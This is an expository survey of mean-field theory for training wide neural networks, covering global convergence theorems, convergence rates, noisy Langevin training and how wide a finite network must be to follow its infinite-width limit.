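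A distribution is stationary if ∇Ψ is zero wherever there are neurons. For it to be a global minimum, Ψ must also be no lower anywhere else. When the output weights are trainable, this means that g(w) = 0 for every w, so no possible neuron correlates with the remaining error.

An infinitely wide ReLU network can converge without reaching the minimum loss. For example, suppose there are two samples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with the label 1, and every neuron starts at a = w = ½. All the neurons have the same velocity, so they move together and the network behaves like a single neuron. They converge to a = w = 1, where the output is 1 at x = 1 but 0 at x = −1, and the average loss is ¼. No neuron is active at x = −1, so no small movement can reduce the error there.

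The global minimum has zero loss and can be reached, for example, by putting half of the neurons at (2, 1) and half at (2, −1). Along the mixture from the stuck distribution to this one, the loss is ¼(1 − s)², which falls to zero. But the mixture requires neurons to jump from positive to negative w.

Neurons that start close together, even if not at exactly the same point, can also get trapped. Mei and colleagues prove that if Ψ has zero gradient at a shared position and curves upwards in every direction there, all neurons that start close enough converge to that position exponentially fast. This can happen only with fixed output weights, because when the output weight a is trained, Ψ = a·g(w) is linear in a and has no curvature in that direction. Chizat and Bach use this linear structure, or a similar scaling property, to rule out bad limits.

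### The Chizat-Bach theorem

The main version of the theorem applies to neurons that are homogeneous of degree two, meaning that multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a positive λ multiplies its output by λ². The ReLU neuron aσ(w·x) has this property. The loss must be a smooth convex function of the output. The starting distribution must lie in a bounded region, and its support must separate a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, meaning that every continuous path between the two spheres crosses the support. A uniform distribution on a sphere qualifies, because it has neurons in every direction. Under these conditions and a technical one on the regularity of Ψ, if the Wasserstein gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum.

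The proof assumes that the flow converges to a distribution ν that is not a global minimum, and derives a contradiction. Since the loss is convex, Ψ(·; ν) must be negative in some direction. By homogeneity, it is negative along the whole ray, and its magnitude grows with the square of the distance from the origin. Chizat and Bach consider the cone of directions in which Ψ is below −η on the unit sphere, choosing η > 0 so that the slope of Ψ does not vanish on the cone's boundary. Neurons move down the slope of Ψ, so those at the boundary move into the cone. Inside the cone, their distance from the origin grows at least like e^(ηt). This remains true as long as the distribution is close to ν. If the cone contains any mass, its contribution eventually grows so large that the distribution must move away from ν.

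The remaining step is to show that the cone contains mass. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, who give a similar argument for the squared loss, note that this step would be unnecessary if the limit still had neurons everywhere. The flow can stop only where g is zero, so g would then be zero for all w. But neurons can gather in a few places as time goes to infinity, so Chizat and Bach use a topological argument at finite times. The flow deforms the starting distribution continuously, and no neuron can reach the origin in finite time, because a neuron's speed is at most proportional to its distance from the origin. A surface that encloses the origin at the start therefore still encloses it at any later time, so every direction keeps some neurons.

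The two-sample example shows the escape. Suppose 99 per cent of the neurons are stuck at (1, 1) and 1 per cent start at a = 0.01, w = −0.01. The small group is active only at x = −1. Its contribution u to the output there starts at 10^−6 and follows du/dt = u(1 − u). It reaches ½ after about 13.8 time units, and the loss then goes to zero. If one neuron in a million starts at the second position, u takes about 23 time units to reach ½.

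The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks with the usual weights. The gradient of a ReLU neuron jumps, and Chizat and Bach show that gradient flow may then not be well defined, even for a finite network. They replace each weight with a signed square, v|v|, and fix the sign of each neuron's output. The resulting network can represent the same functions but has smooth enough gradients.

A second version covers bounded activations such as the sigmoid, for which the output is homogeneous only in the output weight a. All neurons can start with a = 0, provided their hidden weights cover the whole space. During an escape, the output weights grow linearly rather than exponentially. Petit and colleagues later corrected the proof of this case. When the hidden weights are very large, the slope of Ψ becomes very small, so even a small change in the distribution could reverse the slope and let neurons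 leave the region. The corrected proof needs an extra assumption to exclude this.

### What the theorem leaves open

Chizat and Bach could not prove that the flow converges. A proof would need to show that the distribution stays in a bounded region and that the loss does not become too flat near stationary points, and they knew of no general result that does this. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also could not rule out that some neurons move off to infinity, although a penalty on large weights could prevent it. Some common tasks have no global minimum for the flow to converge to, such as minimizing the cross-entropy loss on training data that the network can classify perfectly.

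The proof also gives no convergence rate. It shows that training must leave the neighbourhood of a bad stationary point, but not how soon, or how many such points it may visit. The escape time in the two-sample example depends on how much mass starts in the right place, and the theorem requires only that this mass be positive.

For finite networks, Chizat and Bach prove a result that holds in the limit of large width. If the infinitely wide network's gradient flow converges, then for any tolerance ε, its loss comes within ε/2 of the lowest possible loss by some time. At that time, the loss of any sufficiently wide finite network is within ε/2 of the infinite network's loss, and under gradient flow it never rises afterwards. Every network wider than some m₀ therefore ends with a loss within ε of the global minimum, but neither the time nor m₀ is known.

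The escape argument gives some idea of what determines m₀. To leave a bad stationary point, a finite network needs at least one neuron in the right cone. In 100 dimensions, if the cone contains all directions within 60 degrees of its axis, only about one in 20 million random directions falls inside it. A network of realistic size would probably start with no neuron in the cone and depend on neurons moving into it during training.

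Chizat and Bach's experiments were more encouraging. In a small teacher-student task with four teacher neurons, a ReLU student failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. They also compared gradient descent with a simpler method that spreads fixed neurons over the whole space and trains only the output weights. The simpler method has a similar guarantee as the number of neurons goes to infinity, but the number it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. In several synthetic tasks, gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the smallest possible solution.

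### Escape regions without exact homogeneity

In May 2026, Petit and colleagues extended the conditional theorem to activations such as GELU and SiLU, smooth variants of ReLU that are not exactly homogeneous. Their results also cover networks with several outputs and a single attention layer.

They begin by separating the general argument from the details of the activation. An escape region for a distribution ν is a set of weights that contains an open set and has the following property: as long as the current distribution stays close to ν, every neuron that starts in the region keeps Ψ below a fixed negative number −η. The velocity equation gives

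d/dt ½‖a‖² = −a·g(w) = −Ψ(ω; ρ) ≥ η,

so the squared output weights of these neurons grow at least linearly in time. If the region has positive mass, the average of ‖a‖² over all neurons goes to infinity, which is incompatible with convergence in the Wasserstein distance. To prove the conditional theorem for a new model, it is therefore enough to find an escape region for every distribution that is not a global minimum. The starting distribution must have full support, so that no region is empty, and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Gaussian starting weights, which Chizat and Bach's boundedness condition excludes, meet both requirements.

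Such a region is harder to construct when there are several outputs. If a is a single number, its sign determines whether a neuron moves up or down the slope of g, and the sign does not change while a is growing. If a is a vector, it can rotate while w moves, which can carry the neuron out of the region. Petit and colleagues construct three kinds of region.

| Activation | Outputs | Weights in the escape region | Main assumptions |
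|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, tanh | One | Large a, with w where a·g(w) is negative | Inputs have a continuous density with light enough tails |
| GELU, SiLU | Any number | Both a and w large, and of similar size | Inputs have a density |
| Sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU | Any number | Large a, with w near a preferred value | ‖g‖² has a non-degenerate local maximum |

For GELU and SiLU, the second construction relies on both functions looking like ReLU far from the origin. There, Ψ is approximately ‖a‖ ‖w‖ times a function of the two directions, so a modified form of the homogeneous argument works. The result requires the inputs to have a density, so it does not cover a finite training set.

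The third construction allows finite data sets. It requires a point where the correlation ‖g(w)‖ has a local maximum with strictly negative curvature in every direction. Neurons near this point move towards it while their output weights grow. But such a point must exist for every distribution that is not a global minimum, and nobody has shown that this holds for ordinary learning tasks. The first two constructions also need a regularity condition on Ψ, which Petit and colleagues expect to be mild but cannot verify in general. The case of bounded activations with several outputs remains open without the condition on ‖g‖².

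Attention is the operation in a transformer that forms a weighted average of the input tokens. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own parameters, and when the layer averages the heads' outputs, each head can be treated as a neuron. Petit and colleagues let the number of heads go to infinity. For inputs and outputs with more than one dimension, their theorem relies on the third construction. In a standard head, the weights of the average depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. Petit and colleagues train this product directly, because training the two matrices separately violates their bounds on the gradients. Their model is also a single layer without the other parts of a transformer, so we can learn little from the theorem about how real transformers train.

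These theorems extend the range of models for which a limit of training must be a global minimum, but they all still assume that training converges.

### More than one hidden layer

The derivation carries over easily to networks that average the outputs of many small deep networks. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden treat each small network as one particle, whose weights form a list of fixed length, so the output is still linear in the particle distribution.

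This description fails for ordinary deep networks, in which all the hidden layers are wide. A neuron in the second hidden layer has m incoming weights, so its list of weights grows without bound as the width increases. Each of these weights connects a pair of neurons, and separate distributions for each layer do not record which neurons are paired. The first layer's output also passes through another nonlinearity, so the network's output is no longer linear in the first layer's distribution and the loss is no longer convex. In *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019) find that the limit depends on whole paths of weights from the input to the output, and describe the proof as more than a straightforward extension of the two-layer case.

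Independent random starting weights cause a further problem. With the 1/m scaling, the input to neuron j of the second hidden layer is

(1/m) Σ W_ji σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to m.

If the weights W_ji are independent with the same distribution, this average tends to the same value for every j. With 10,000 neurons and weights of order one, the averages differ by about 0.01, so all neurons in the layer initially compute almost the same function. In a network with three or more hidden layers, the error signals reaching a middle layer's neurons are also averages over independent weights, so these neurons initially change alike too.

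Nguyen's *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) was an early treatment of the multilayer case. Nguyen and Pham then developed a rigorous framework in which each neuron has a random label and the weight between two neurons is a function of both labels. In the limit, these functions change during training according to a system of differential equations, and a finite network corresponds to a random sample of labels. The framework also allows dependent initial weights.

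For networks with two hidden layers, Pham and Nguyen proved a conditional convergence theorem that does not rely on convexity. They used a topological argument similar to Chizat and Bach's to show that the first layer's weights keep covering the whole space at every finite time. The first layer can therefore still approximate any function, which rules out limits with a remaining error that training could reduce. Their theorem also assumes that training converges. *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) simplifies the problem by training only some of the layers.

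## How fast does training converge in the infinite-width limit?

In high dimensions, even an infinitely wide network can learn some targets so slowly that halving its loss takes millions of times longer than all the training before it. Adding noise to training gives an exponential rate, but the guaranteed rate shrinks exponentially as the noise gets weaker. Without noise, a theorem from March 2026 gives a polynomial rate for ReLU networks that start close enough to a very smooth target. Linear rates under the 1/m scaling exist only in special cases.

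### Rough targets in high dimensions

Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, proved that no amount of width guarantees a fast rate for every target. The inputs are uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d, and the slope of the activation is bounded, as it is for ReLU and tanh. They show that there is a target function, with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1, for which gradient flow under the 1/m scaling satisfies

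limsup t^γ F(ρ_t) = ∞ as t → ∞, for every γ > 4/(d − 2).

Here F is the excess population loss. For such a γ and any constant C, F exceeds C/t^γ at arbitrarily late times, though it may fall faster for a while. The result holds at every width, including infinite width. It also limits how fast the population loss can fall when the network trains on a finite sample.

With d = 102, the critical exponent is 4/100 = 1/25. If the loss falls like t^(−1/25), halving the loss multiplies the training time by 2^25, or about 34 million. With d = 10, the exponent is 1/2 and the factor is 4.

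The proof first limits how large the weights can become. Let N be the average squared length of the neurons' weight vectors. Since dF/dt = −∫ ‖∇Ψ‖² dρ, the root-mean-square speed of the neurons is √(−dF/dt), and √N cannot grow faster than that. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

√N(t) ≤ √N(0) + √(t F(0)),

so N grows at most in proportion to t. Applying the same bound from a late starting time, when little further decrease in the loss remains, shows that N(t)/t even tends to zero.

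The second part of the proof shows that networks with small weights approximate some functions poorly. Many distributions of neurons aσ(w·x + b) can produce the same function, and the function's Barron norm is the smallest average of |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b|) among them, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. The network's Barron norm is at most a constant times N, so at time t it is at most of order t. For the target in the theorem, the root-mean-square error of the best approximation with Barron norm B falls no faster than about B^(−2/(d−2)). Substituting t for B and squaring the error gives the exponent 4/(d − 2).

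Such targets exist because functions with a bounded slope can be much more irregular than functions with a bounded Barron norm. The difference appears when a function's average over the cube is estimated from n random points. For all functions with Barron norm at most 1, the error is of order 1/√n. For functions with slope at most 1, it can be of order n^(−1/d). For instance, the distance to the nearest of the n points is zero at all n points but positive everywhere else. With a million points and d = 102, 1/√n is 0.001 and n^(−1/d) is about 0.87.

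The rate is slow because the target has no finite Barron norm, so the weights would have to grow forever to fit it, and not because the problem is nonconvex. Wojtowytsch and E compare this with minimising a convex function of one variable that has no minimum, such as x^(−0.1) for positive x. Under gradient flow this function decreases like t^(−1/21), so halving its value means multiplying the training time by about two million. They conclude that a convergence proof for the infinite-width limit must either assume that a minimiser exists or allow slow rates in high dimensions.

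Their experiments with 1,500 ReLU neurons and 20,000 samples agree with this. The loss curves for a target with a finite Barron norm were almost the same in every dimension d tested, but training on a target without one became noticeably slower as d grew. With only 4,000 samples in 250 dimensions, the training loss for the second target fell quickly while the population loss rose.

### An exponential rate from noise

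Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds independent Gaussian noise to the movement of every neuron:

dω_i = −∇Ψ(ω_i; ρ) dt + √(2τ) dB_i,

where B_i is Brownian motion and the temperature τ sets the strength of the noise. The loss F now includes a penalty, the average of (λ/2)‖ω‖² over the neurons, which keeps the noise from carrying them off to infinity. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the transport equation gains a diffusion term:

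∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ∇Ψ) + τΔρ.

This is the Wasserstein gradient flow of

F_τ(ρ) = F(ρ) + τ ∫ ρ log ρ.

The added term is −τ times the entropy of ρ. It is large for concentrated distributions, so minimising F_τ keeps the neurons spread out.

Mei and colleagues had shown that noisy training converges to the unique minimiser of F_τ, but they gave no rate. In early 2022, two papers independently derived an exponential rate by the same argument: *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, by Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, and *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, by Chizat.

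They compare ρ with the distribution

π(ω) ∝ e^(−Ψ(ω; ρ)/τ),

which the neurons would settle into if Ψ kept its current form. At the minimiser ρ*, the two distributions coincide. The velocity of the mass in ρ is −τ∇log(ρ/π), so

dF_τ/dt = −τ² ∫ ‖∇log(ρ/π)‖² dρ.

A rate requires a lower bound on this integral. The log-Sobolev inequality with constant α provides one:

∫ ‖∇log(ρ/π)‖² dρ ≥ 2α KL(ρ‖π),

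where KL(ρ‖π) = ∫ ρ log(ρ/π) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the distributions are equal. The inequality has to hold with the same α for every π that occurs during training.

The remaining step uses the convexity of F in ρ. A convex function lies above its tangents, so F(ρ) − F(ρ*) is at most ∫ Ψ(ω; ρ) d(ρ − ρ*). Adding the entropy terms gives

F_τ(ρ) − F_τ(ρ*) ≤ τ KL(ρ‖π) − τ KL(ρ*‖π) ≤ τ KL(ρ‖π).

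Together, the three relations imply that the gap F_τ(ρ) − F_τ(ρ*) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2ατt). The log-Sobolev inequality replaces the bound ‖∇F‖² ≥ cF used in the proofs for finite networks. Unlike the Chizat-Bach theorem, which assumes that training converges, this argument proves convergence from any initial ρ at which F_τ is finite.

Nitanda and colleagues also treat discrete steps. With a step size of order εατ, an infinitely wide network comes within ε of the minimum of F_τ after a number of steps of order

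log(1/ε)/(ε α² τ²).

### What happens as the noise gets weaker

The number of steps depends strongly on α, which can be extremely small. Chizat bounds it for the logistic loss and neurons whose output has absolute value at most K. Without the data, π would be a Gaussian distribution with variance τ/λ in each direction, for which α = λ/τ. The data add a term between −K and K to Ψ, which changes the exponent −Ψ/τ by amounts that differ by at most 2K/τ between any two points. By a standard perturbation result, this can reduce α by a factor of at most e^(2K/τ). Therefore

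α ≥ (λ/τ) e^(−2K/τ),

and the guaranteed exponential rate is 2λe^(−2K/τ). With K = 1, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the guaranteed training time by e^18, or about 66 million. Reducing it to 0.01 multiplies the time by about 10^86.

This is only a lower bound on α, but there is a physical reason to expect exponential slowing. If Ψ has two valleys separated by a barrier of height h, noise at temperature τ takes time of order e^(h/τ) to carry a neuron across. Tsipory and colleagues say that the log-Sobolev constant typically worsens exponentially, which is why their proof for finite networks does not use the log-Sobolev inequality.

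Stronger noise shortens the guaranteed convergence time but changes the end point. At the minimiser of F_τ, the loss F can exceed its minimum by an amount of order τ log(1/τ). Getting within ε of the noiseless optimum may therefore require a temperature τ of about ε or less, and the guaranteed time is then exponential in 1/ε.

One can also anneal the noise by lowering the temperature τ during training. Chizat proves that if τ falls like C/log t, with C large enough, the loss approaches its noiseless minimum with an excess of at most order log log t/log t. If the excess fell like 1/log t, halving it would require squaring the training time, for example from 10^6 to 10^12 steps. When τ falls faster, convergence can fail even for neurons that do not interact.

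Faster schedules can still work in practice. On a two-dimensional test problem with 50 particles, Chizat lowered the temperature like 1/t, a schedule the theory does not cover, and consistently reached lower losses than gradient descent without noise, which got stuck in poorer local minima. Glasgow and Bruna observe in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (November 2026) that shallow networks that learn features typically need annealed noise, which leads to exponential running times.

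The constant does not worsen in every task. For a teacher with a single neuron, *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (2024) finds that the log-Sobolev constant at the optimum can be independent of the temperature, whereas a global analysis suggests exponential dependence. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Wang and Chizat, 2026) shows that once ρ is close enough to ρ*, the rate depends on the Poincaré constant of ρ*, which is never smaller than its log-Sobolev constant. The Poincaré constant can still be exponentially small if ρ* has several separated peaks, and the result does not cover the time needed to get close to ρ*.

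Chizat's bound on α also requires each neuron's output to be bounded and smooth in its weights. An ordinary neuron aσ(w·x) with a trainable output weight a is unbounded, and a ReLU neuron is also not smooth.

### Neurons as charges

Without noise, the convexity of F in ρ does not give a convergence rate. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) describes global convergence as out of reach in general for quadratic losses of this kind. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) obtain rates in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* by assuming that the target and the starting distribution are smooth.

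They assume that the labels come from an infinitely wide teacher with neuron distribution ν. The population loss is then

½ ∫∫ K(ω, ω′) d(ρ − ν)(ω) d(ρ − ν)(ω′),

where K is the interaction U between two neurons from the formula of Mei and colleagues. Such an expression is called a kernel mean discrepancy. It has the form of an electrostatic energy, in which the student's neurons are positive charges that repel each other and are attracted by a fixed negative background ν.

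The kernel K of a real network is complicated, so Chizat and colleagues first study a simpler family of kernels on the d-dimensional torus, a cube whose opposite faces are joined. There, the difference ρ − ν is a sum of waves. A wave with frequency k contributes to the loss in proportion to its squared amplitude times |k|^(−2s), where s ≥ 1 is fixed. Increasing s reduces the effect of the distribution's fine details on the loss.

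If ν is uniform and ρ is already close to it, each wave shrinks independently, like

exp(−(2π|k|)^(2−2s) t).

For s = 1, all waves shrink at the same rate. For s = 2, a wave with frequency 10 takes 100 times as long to shrink as one with frequency 1, and a wave with frequency 100 takes 10,000 times as long, so no single exponential rate holds for all waves. But if ρ and ν are smooth, the high-frequency waves are small from the start, which gives a polynomial rate.

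The case s = 1 is the Coulomb force between electric charges. If the densities of ν and the starting distribution are bounded and at least c > 0 everywhere, the flow converges from any such start and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2ct). The proof is short. The density of ρ never falls below the smaller of the two initial minimum densities, so

∫ ‖∇Ψ‖² dρ ≥ c ∫ ‖∇Ψ‖² dω = 2cF,

which is again the usual bound for a linear rate. The starting density may even be zero in places, because the flow fills such holes exponentially fast. In experiments where the target density had holes, however, the exponential rate disappeared.

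For s > 1, the density can fall below its initial minimum, and the squared gradient is no longer at least a constant times the loss. Chizat and colleagues assume that the starting density has γ > d/2 derivatives and the target density γ + s, all with finite mean square, and that both densities are at least c > 0. If the initial loss is also small enough, the loss falls at least as fast as

t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)).

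As long as the densities stay smooth and positive, the squared gradient is at least a constant times F^β, with β = 1 + (s − 1)/(γ + s), which implies this rate. Most of the proof establishes that the densities do stay smooth and positive. The exponent cannot be improved under these assumptions.

### A local rate for ReLU networks

For inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the population loss of a two-layer ReLU network behaves like the torus model with s = (d + 2)/2. (The paper writes (d + 3)/2 because its d is the dimension of the sphere, which is one less.) Since scaling a ReLU neuron only scales its output, it is enough to know how much output weight the network has in each direction w/‖w‖. Training moves this weight over the sphere and also increases or decreases it in place:

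∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ∇Ψ) − 4Ψρ.

Chizat and colleagues prove that the loss falls at least as fast as t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)) here too, provided the starting density has γ ≥ s − 1 derivatives and the target density has one more. With 100 input dimensions, s is 51, and the least smoothness allowed, γ = 50, gives a rate of t^(−2.02). At that rate, training must run about 100 times as long to reduce the loss by a factor of 10,000. At the rate t^(−1/25) from the lower bound for rough targets, it would have to run 10^100 times as long.

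The difference comes from the smoothness of the targets. Wojtowytsch and E require only that the target have a bounded slope, whereas in the example with 100 input dimensions it must have 102 derivatives with finite mean square.

The theorem also assumes that all output weights are positive and that the target is even, meaning it takes the same value at x and −x. The network can then represent any sufficiently smooth even function, but only after a large enough constant is added to the function. The dimension d must also be even, although Chizat and colleagues expect this to be a technicality. Because ν needs a positive density in every direction, the theorem excludes all teachers with finitely many neurons, including those in the experiments of Safran and Shamir.

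The result is also local, since it requires the initial loss to be below some δ. It therefore describes the final phase of training and leaves out the plateaus and saddles that can take up most of training from a random start. Both δ and the constant that sets the time scale depend on the dimension, the smoothness and the minimum density, and the theorem does not give their values. Chizat and colleagues think that some condition on the initial loss may be necessary for s > 1, because Safran and Shamir found strict spurious minima in closely related finite networks. For s = 1, a theorem from electrostatics rules out such minima, which would correspond to stable arrangements of point charges.

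In the paper's experiments, training always converged to the global minimum, even from initializations the theorem does not cover. The student and teacher networks each had 800 ReLU neurons, but the inputs were only two-dimensional. The loss fell slightly faster than the theorem guarantees.

### Linear rates in special cases

Some networks under the 1/m scaling converge at a linear rate without added noise. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees*, prove this for the training loss when the n inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. In their setup, gradient flow trains only the hidden weights, and each output weight is fixed at c or −c, chosen at random.

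Let G be the matrix with entries x_i·x_j/d and μ its smallest eigenvalue, which is positive because the inputs are linearly independent. If the slope of the activation has absolute value at least k everywhere, as for leaky ReLU, the summed squared error satisfies

dF/dt ≤ −2c²μk² F.

This holds however far the weights move. But the assumption on the inputs makes the task easy. Since w·x_j can take any chosen value on each sample, a single leaky ReLU neuron can fit all the labels.

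When the slope of ReLU or tanh is zero or close to it for a sample, that sample stops influencing the neuron. The proof shows that if c is large enough, the share of responsive neurons cannot drop much unless the loss drops too. A width of order (1 + c²) log n is then sufficient. Unlike in lazy training, the hidden neurons' inputs have to change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. But the guaranteed change is proportional to 1/c, so the large output weights that the proof needs also make it smaller.

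Common data sets violate the condition n ≤ d. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each. Chen and colleagues remove the condition by passing the inputs through an extra layer of about n² fixed random neurons and training only the next layer. In an experiment with random labels and 20 input dimensions, an ordinary two-layer network still converged at a nearly linear rate with 40 samples, but convergence slowed as the number of samples grew.

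Linear networks are another special case. The neuron distribution affects their training only through its second moments, so the same equations describe finite and infinite widths. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) uses these equations to prove an exponential convergence rate for two-layer networks.

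## How wide must a finite network be to follow the infinite-width limit?

For some learning tasks, a width that grows polynomially with the input dimension d is enough for a finite network to follow its infinite-width limit until the loss is low. The standard argument needs a width exponential in the training time, because it allows small differences between the two networks to grow at a constant exponential rate throughout training. Newer proofs track how fast these differences actually grow. A theorem from 2026 covers unlimited training time, but only if the infinite-width network's loss falls fast enough, a condition that excludes rough target functions.

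### Real and ideal neurons

Propagation of chaos means that the m neurons of a finite network stay close to m independent draws from the mean-field distribution ρ. To prove it, theorists pair each real neuron with an ideal one that starts from the same weights. The real neurons follow gradient flow on the finite network's loss. Each ideal neuron moves with the velocity −∇Ψ(ω; ρ) of the infinite network, so the other m − 1 do not affect it. The ideal neurons therefore remain independent draws from ρ as it evolves.

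Let f be the output of the infinite network, f̄ the average output of the ideal neurons and f̂ that of the real ones. Then

‖f − f̂‖² ≤ 2‖f − f̄‖² + 2‖f̄ − f̂‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the mean square over the inputs. The first term on the right is ordinary sampling error, which is of order 1/m. If the neurons' outputs have variance 1, then ‖f − f̄‖² is about 0.0001 for 10,000 neurons.

The second term is the coupling error. It starts at zero, but a finite sample represents ρ imperfectly, so each real neuron's velocity is off by about 1/√m. This error displaces the neurons, which changes the network's output and, in turn, changes the velocities further.

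Suppose a displacement of the neurons changes their velocities by at most C/2 times its size. The distance between real and ideal neurons then grows at a rate of at most C/2 times itself, plus the sampling error of about 1/√m. Grönwall's inequality, the standard tool for such feedback, bounds the squared gap between the outputs after time T by a constant times

e^(CT)/m.

Mei and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2018. If C = 1 and we ignore the other constants, a squared gap of 0.01 requires about 2.2 million neurons for T = 10, 5 × 10^10 for T = 20 and 2 × 10^19 for T = 40.

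Errors sometimes do grow exponentially. For a one-direction target with information exponent 2, the overlap grows exponentially for a time of order log d, and so does any small error in the overlap. The factor e^(CT) is then a power of d, so the required width is polynomial in d, with an exponent that depends on the constant C.

### Comparing the error with the signal

Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, controlled this power for a class of targets that depend on one direction. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the label is h(v·x), where h is an unknown even polynomial of degree four. The student's weight vectors have unit length, its output weights are all 1/m, and its activation is another polynomial of degree four. To fit the target perfectly, the neurons' overlaps with v must have the right mean square and mean fourth power.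 Because h and the activation differ, pointing every neuron along v doesn't achieve this.

During the first phase, almost all overlaps grow by the same factor, about √d up to logarithmic factors. The proof compares the growth of the coupling error directly with that of the overlaps. If the error grew at twice the rate of the overlaps, its square would grow by a factor of d² instead of d, and the required width would be d times larger.

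The proof also has to show that the infinite network converges. At some saddles, the loss is positive but all neurons have the same overlap and zero velocity, and these saddles need not be strict. Mahankali and colleagues show that the neurons stay spread out enough to avoid them. Their proof tracks log(z/√(1 − z²)) for each overlap z and bounds how the differences between neurons change.

The theorem requires roughly d^4.05 neurons and d^3.1 samples. For d = 1,000, that is about 10^12 neurons and 2 × 10^9 samples. Any method with a fixed kernel that depends only on the inner products of the inputs needs roughly d^4 samples, or 10^12 for the same d. The guarantee also holds for projected gradient descent with a polynomially small step size and a polynomial number of steps. This method rescales the weight vectors to unit length after each step.

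However, the loss it guarantees falls only like 1/(log log d)², where d is the input dimension. Ignoring constants, this is still about 0.15 when d is one million.

Training times depend on how each paper scales its inputs and activation. The time of order log d here holds when the activation's quadratic coefficient has constant size. For a quartic approximation of ReLU on unit-length inputs, this coefficient is about 1/√d, and training takes time of order d log d. All velocities are smaller by the same factor of d, so the product CT in Grönwall's bound does not change.

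### Errors on a long plateau

For information exponents k ≥ 3, the initial plateau lasts for a time of order d^((k−2)/2), so Grönwall's bound becomes exponential in a power of d. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) found that the errors grow much more slowly on the plateau than this bound suggests.

For a single neuron with k = 4, ignoring constants, the overlap z follows dz/dt = z³. A small error in z grows at the rate 3z², which is only about 0.003 when z is 0.03. As the overlap rises from z₀ to z, the error grows by a factor of exactly (z/z₀)³. With d = 1,000 and z₀ = 1/√d, the whole escape multiplies the error by about 32,000 and the squared error by 10^9. The escape takes about 500 time units, over which Grönwall's bound with C = 1 would allow the squared error to grow by a factor of e^500, or about 10^217.

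The neurons also affect each other. Let Δ_i be the difference between the weights of real neuron i and its ideal counterpart. To first order,

dΔ_i/dt = D_i Δ_i − (1/m) Σ_j H_ij Δ_j + e_i.

The local Hessian D_i is the derivative of neuron i's velocity with respect to its own position. It amplifies errors in directions where Ψ curves downwards and reduces them where Ψ curves upwards. The interaction Hessian H_ij describes how an error in neuron j affects the velocity of neuron i. The remaining term e_i is of order 1/√m up to powers of d, plus an error from using finitely many training samples.

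On its own, the interaction term can only reduce the average squared error. If many neurons are displaced in the same direction, the output changes, and the gradient pushes them back. Combined with the local term, however, the interaction term could in principle amplify the error. One neuron's error grows as the neuron leaves the saddle, and the interaction passes part of that error to a second neuron that has not yet left. The error grows again when the second neuron leaves. After many such transfers, the error could be exponentially large, even though no single neuron amplified it by more than a polynomial factor.

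Glasgow and colleagues therefore make three main assumptions, for a teacher with finitely many neurons and a student whose weight vectors have unit length:

- Local strong convexity: Ψ curves upwards around each teacher neuron, with a curvature of at least a constant times the square root of the loss. Errors shrink once a student neuron is close to a teacher neuron.
- Stability: a small displacement of one neuron grows by at most a polynomial factor. Its average effect on the neurons that are still far from the teacher is at most of order 1/T.
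- Symmetry: rotations that leave the whole task unchanged can carry any teacher neuron to any other. This is true of orthogonal teacher neurons, of any two teacher neurons, and of a ring of evenly spaced ones, if the inputs are Gaussian.

Under these and some technical conditions, the squared gap between the finite and infinite networks is at most a polynomial in d and T, divided by the smaller of m and the number of samples n.

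Even choosing an error measure is difficult close to the teacher. Suppose the teacher is a single neuron, a tenth of the student's neurons are displaced from it by the same vector of length 1, and the others match it exactly. The output error pushes every neuron in the direction opposite to that vector at a speed of about 0.1. The displaced neurons move towards the teacher, but the other 90 per cent move away from it, so the average displacement rises from 0.1 at a rate of 0.08. The average squared displacement falls, but a few neurons with large errors can dominate it. The proof uses the average displacement plus a term that decreases when the displacements are unbalanced in this way.

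### Polynomial width for one-direction targets

Glasgow and colleagues verify the conditions for one-direction targets with Gaussian inputs and k ≥ 4. The student's activation has to be the same function as the target, an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients. The infinite network reaches a population loss of δ² within a time of order

d^((k−2)/2) δ^(−(k−1)),

measured so that each neuron moves with velocity −∇Ψ. This is the same time scale as for a single neuron. A finite network follows it for this whole period if it has at least d^(13k) neurons and d^(11k) samples.

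For k = 4, this width is d^52 neurons, or about 10^78 at d = 32, the dimension used in the simulations. The theorem shows that the required width is polynomial in d but gives little indication of how wide a network must be in practice.

The simulations suggest that much smaller networks are enough. Glasgow and colleagues compared networks of different widths with a much wider one that contained the same starting neurons. The squared gap between the outputs fell at least as fast as 1/m, beginning at the smallest width tested, 4,096 neurons. They looked for targets that depend on a few directions and break this 1/m decay, but found none, even among tasks that violate their assumptions. They did not vary d and T enough to establish that the required width grows polynomially.

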